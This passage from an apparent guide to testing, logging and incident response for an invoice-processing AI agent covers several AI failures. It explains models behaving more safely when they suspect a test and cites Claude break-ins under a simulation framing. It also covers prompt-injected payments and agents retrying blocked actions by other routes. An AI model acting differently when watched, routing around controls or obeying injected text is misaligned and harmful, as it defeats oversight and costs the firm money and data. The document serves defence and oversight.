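Suppose a model causes harm in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 60% of test runs, the measured rate is

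0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%

If the agent is suspicious only 5% of the time in daily work, the true rate there is about 9.6%. Running more of the same tests would make the 4.6% figure more precise but would not bring it closer to the rate in daily work.

The firm can make the copy more convincing, with believable names and a long email history. It can also compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, though this comparison misses any suspicion the model never writes down. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limit of its assessment the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

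A model that believes it is being tested may also take risks that it would avoid on real systems. In the four break-ins, the instructions said that Claude was in a simulation.

A trial on real work can fill part of the gap. For a few weeks, the agent proposes actions on the firm's actual invoices, and a person carries out the correct ones. The agent still can't pay anyone, but the firm sees what it would have done.

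### What to log

The log should include what the agent received as well as what it did. Anthropic points out that if injected text makes an agent send data out, the log may show only a successful, authorised request. For each important action, the firm should keep the user's request, the content the agent relied on, any approval, the exact action and the receiving system's response. The firm also needs to record the versions of the model and the permission policy, or it may not be able to reproduce the failure.

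| | What to keep | Privacy cost | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | Transcripts, plus the original sound for payments and other high-risk orders | Visitors' voices and private conversations | Delete routine sound within a day or so |
| Screen | The window's name, the text the agent read and the area around important clicks | Customers' data, passwords and private messages | Mask known secrets before saving; keep full screenshots only for high-risk steps |
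| Motion | Motor commands, joint positions, speeds, forces and stops | Staff movements; camera pictures may show people or the inside of a home | Keep the motor data, but save camera pictures only around a collision or stop |

Deleting more data protects privacy but makes some attacks impossible to investigate. For example, a transcript wouldn't show the signal that AudioHijack hides in a recording. A reasonable compromise is to keep the audio that triggered high-risk orders for a fixed period, such as 30 days, and let only a few people open it. The agent should have no permission to read or change the log.

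Large logs are also hard to search. In the first review of its security tests, Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, and the agent missed a set in which Claude had internet access. For a wider review of 481 million transcripts, Anthropic used a simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The invoice firm could likewise start with a list of every payment and outgoing file, which is short enough for a person to check.

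### When to stop the agent

An automatic stop should depend on events that almost never occur in ordinary work:

- The bank reports a payment without a matching approval.
- A planted record, such as an invented customer, appears in outgoing data.
- The agent tries another route to an action that a control has just blocked.
- The log stops arriving while the agent is still working.
- A robot leaves its permitted area or exceeds its force limit.

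No legitimate task needs a planted record, so alarms triggered by one should very rarely be false. HarnessSecurity-Bench uses the same method to detect stolen data. An alarm from an injection filter should suspend only the email and payment tools while someone investigates.

### After an incident

Suppose the bank reports that the agent has sent €900 to an account nobody at the firm recognises. The firm can work through these steps:

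1. **Stop the agent from outside.** Someone pauses its virtual machine and cancels any queued actions. For a robot, they press the physical stop button.

2. **Call the bank.** A recall is more likely to work in the first few minutes, so one person should do this while another handles the remaining steps.

3. **Revoke access.** The firm cancels the agent's tokens, keys and logged-in sessions, starting with those that can move money. Changing a password may leave an existing session open, so someone should try the old session and confirm that it fails. Someone should also pause scheduled jobs, such as the nightly payment run.

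4. **Save the evidence.** This includes a snapshot of the machine, the agent's memory and the logs. Hostile text should go somewhere that no agent reads. When Anthropic staff shared the prompt from their phishing exercise on Slack, a colleague pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. They added a marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

5. **Undo the other effects.** The firm lists them from the bank, mail server and file system, not from the agent's account of what it did. It then restores any files from a backup and warns anyone who received an email.

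6. **Find the cause.** Chen, Liu and colleagues distinguish where a failure becomes visible from where it began. In the safe copy, the firm can repeat the task without the suspicious email. If the payment still goes out, the email probably wasn't the cause. Because models vary from run to run, each version needs several runs.

7. **Clean up what survives a restart.** An injected instruction may remain in the agent's memory, a settings file or a shared folder, and the agent will read it again next time. *HarnessSafe* (2026) tests for this by starting a new session and giving the agent a harmless task that reuses the saved material. The firm can do the same before it reconnects anything.

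8. **Report the incident.** The firm tells the people affected and the agent's maker what it has confirmed, what it only suspects and which access it has shut off. If personal data leaked, EU law generally gives the firm 72 hours from when it becomes aware of the breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. An incomplete first report is acceptable, so the firm shouldn't wait until it knows the cause.

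The firm then adds the incident to its hostile tasks, along with variations in the wording and in how the attack reaches the agent, to check that the fix works for more than the original email. When the agent returns to work, it should at first only read invoices and draft replies. The firm should restore the agent's payment permission last, after the new tests and a trial on real invoices.
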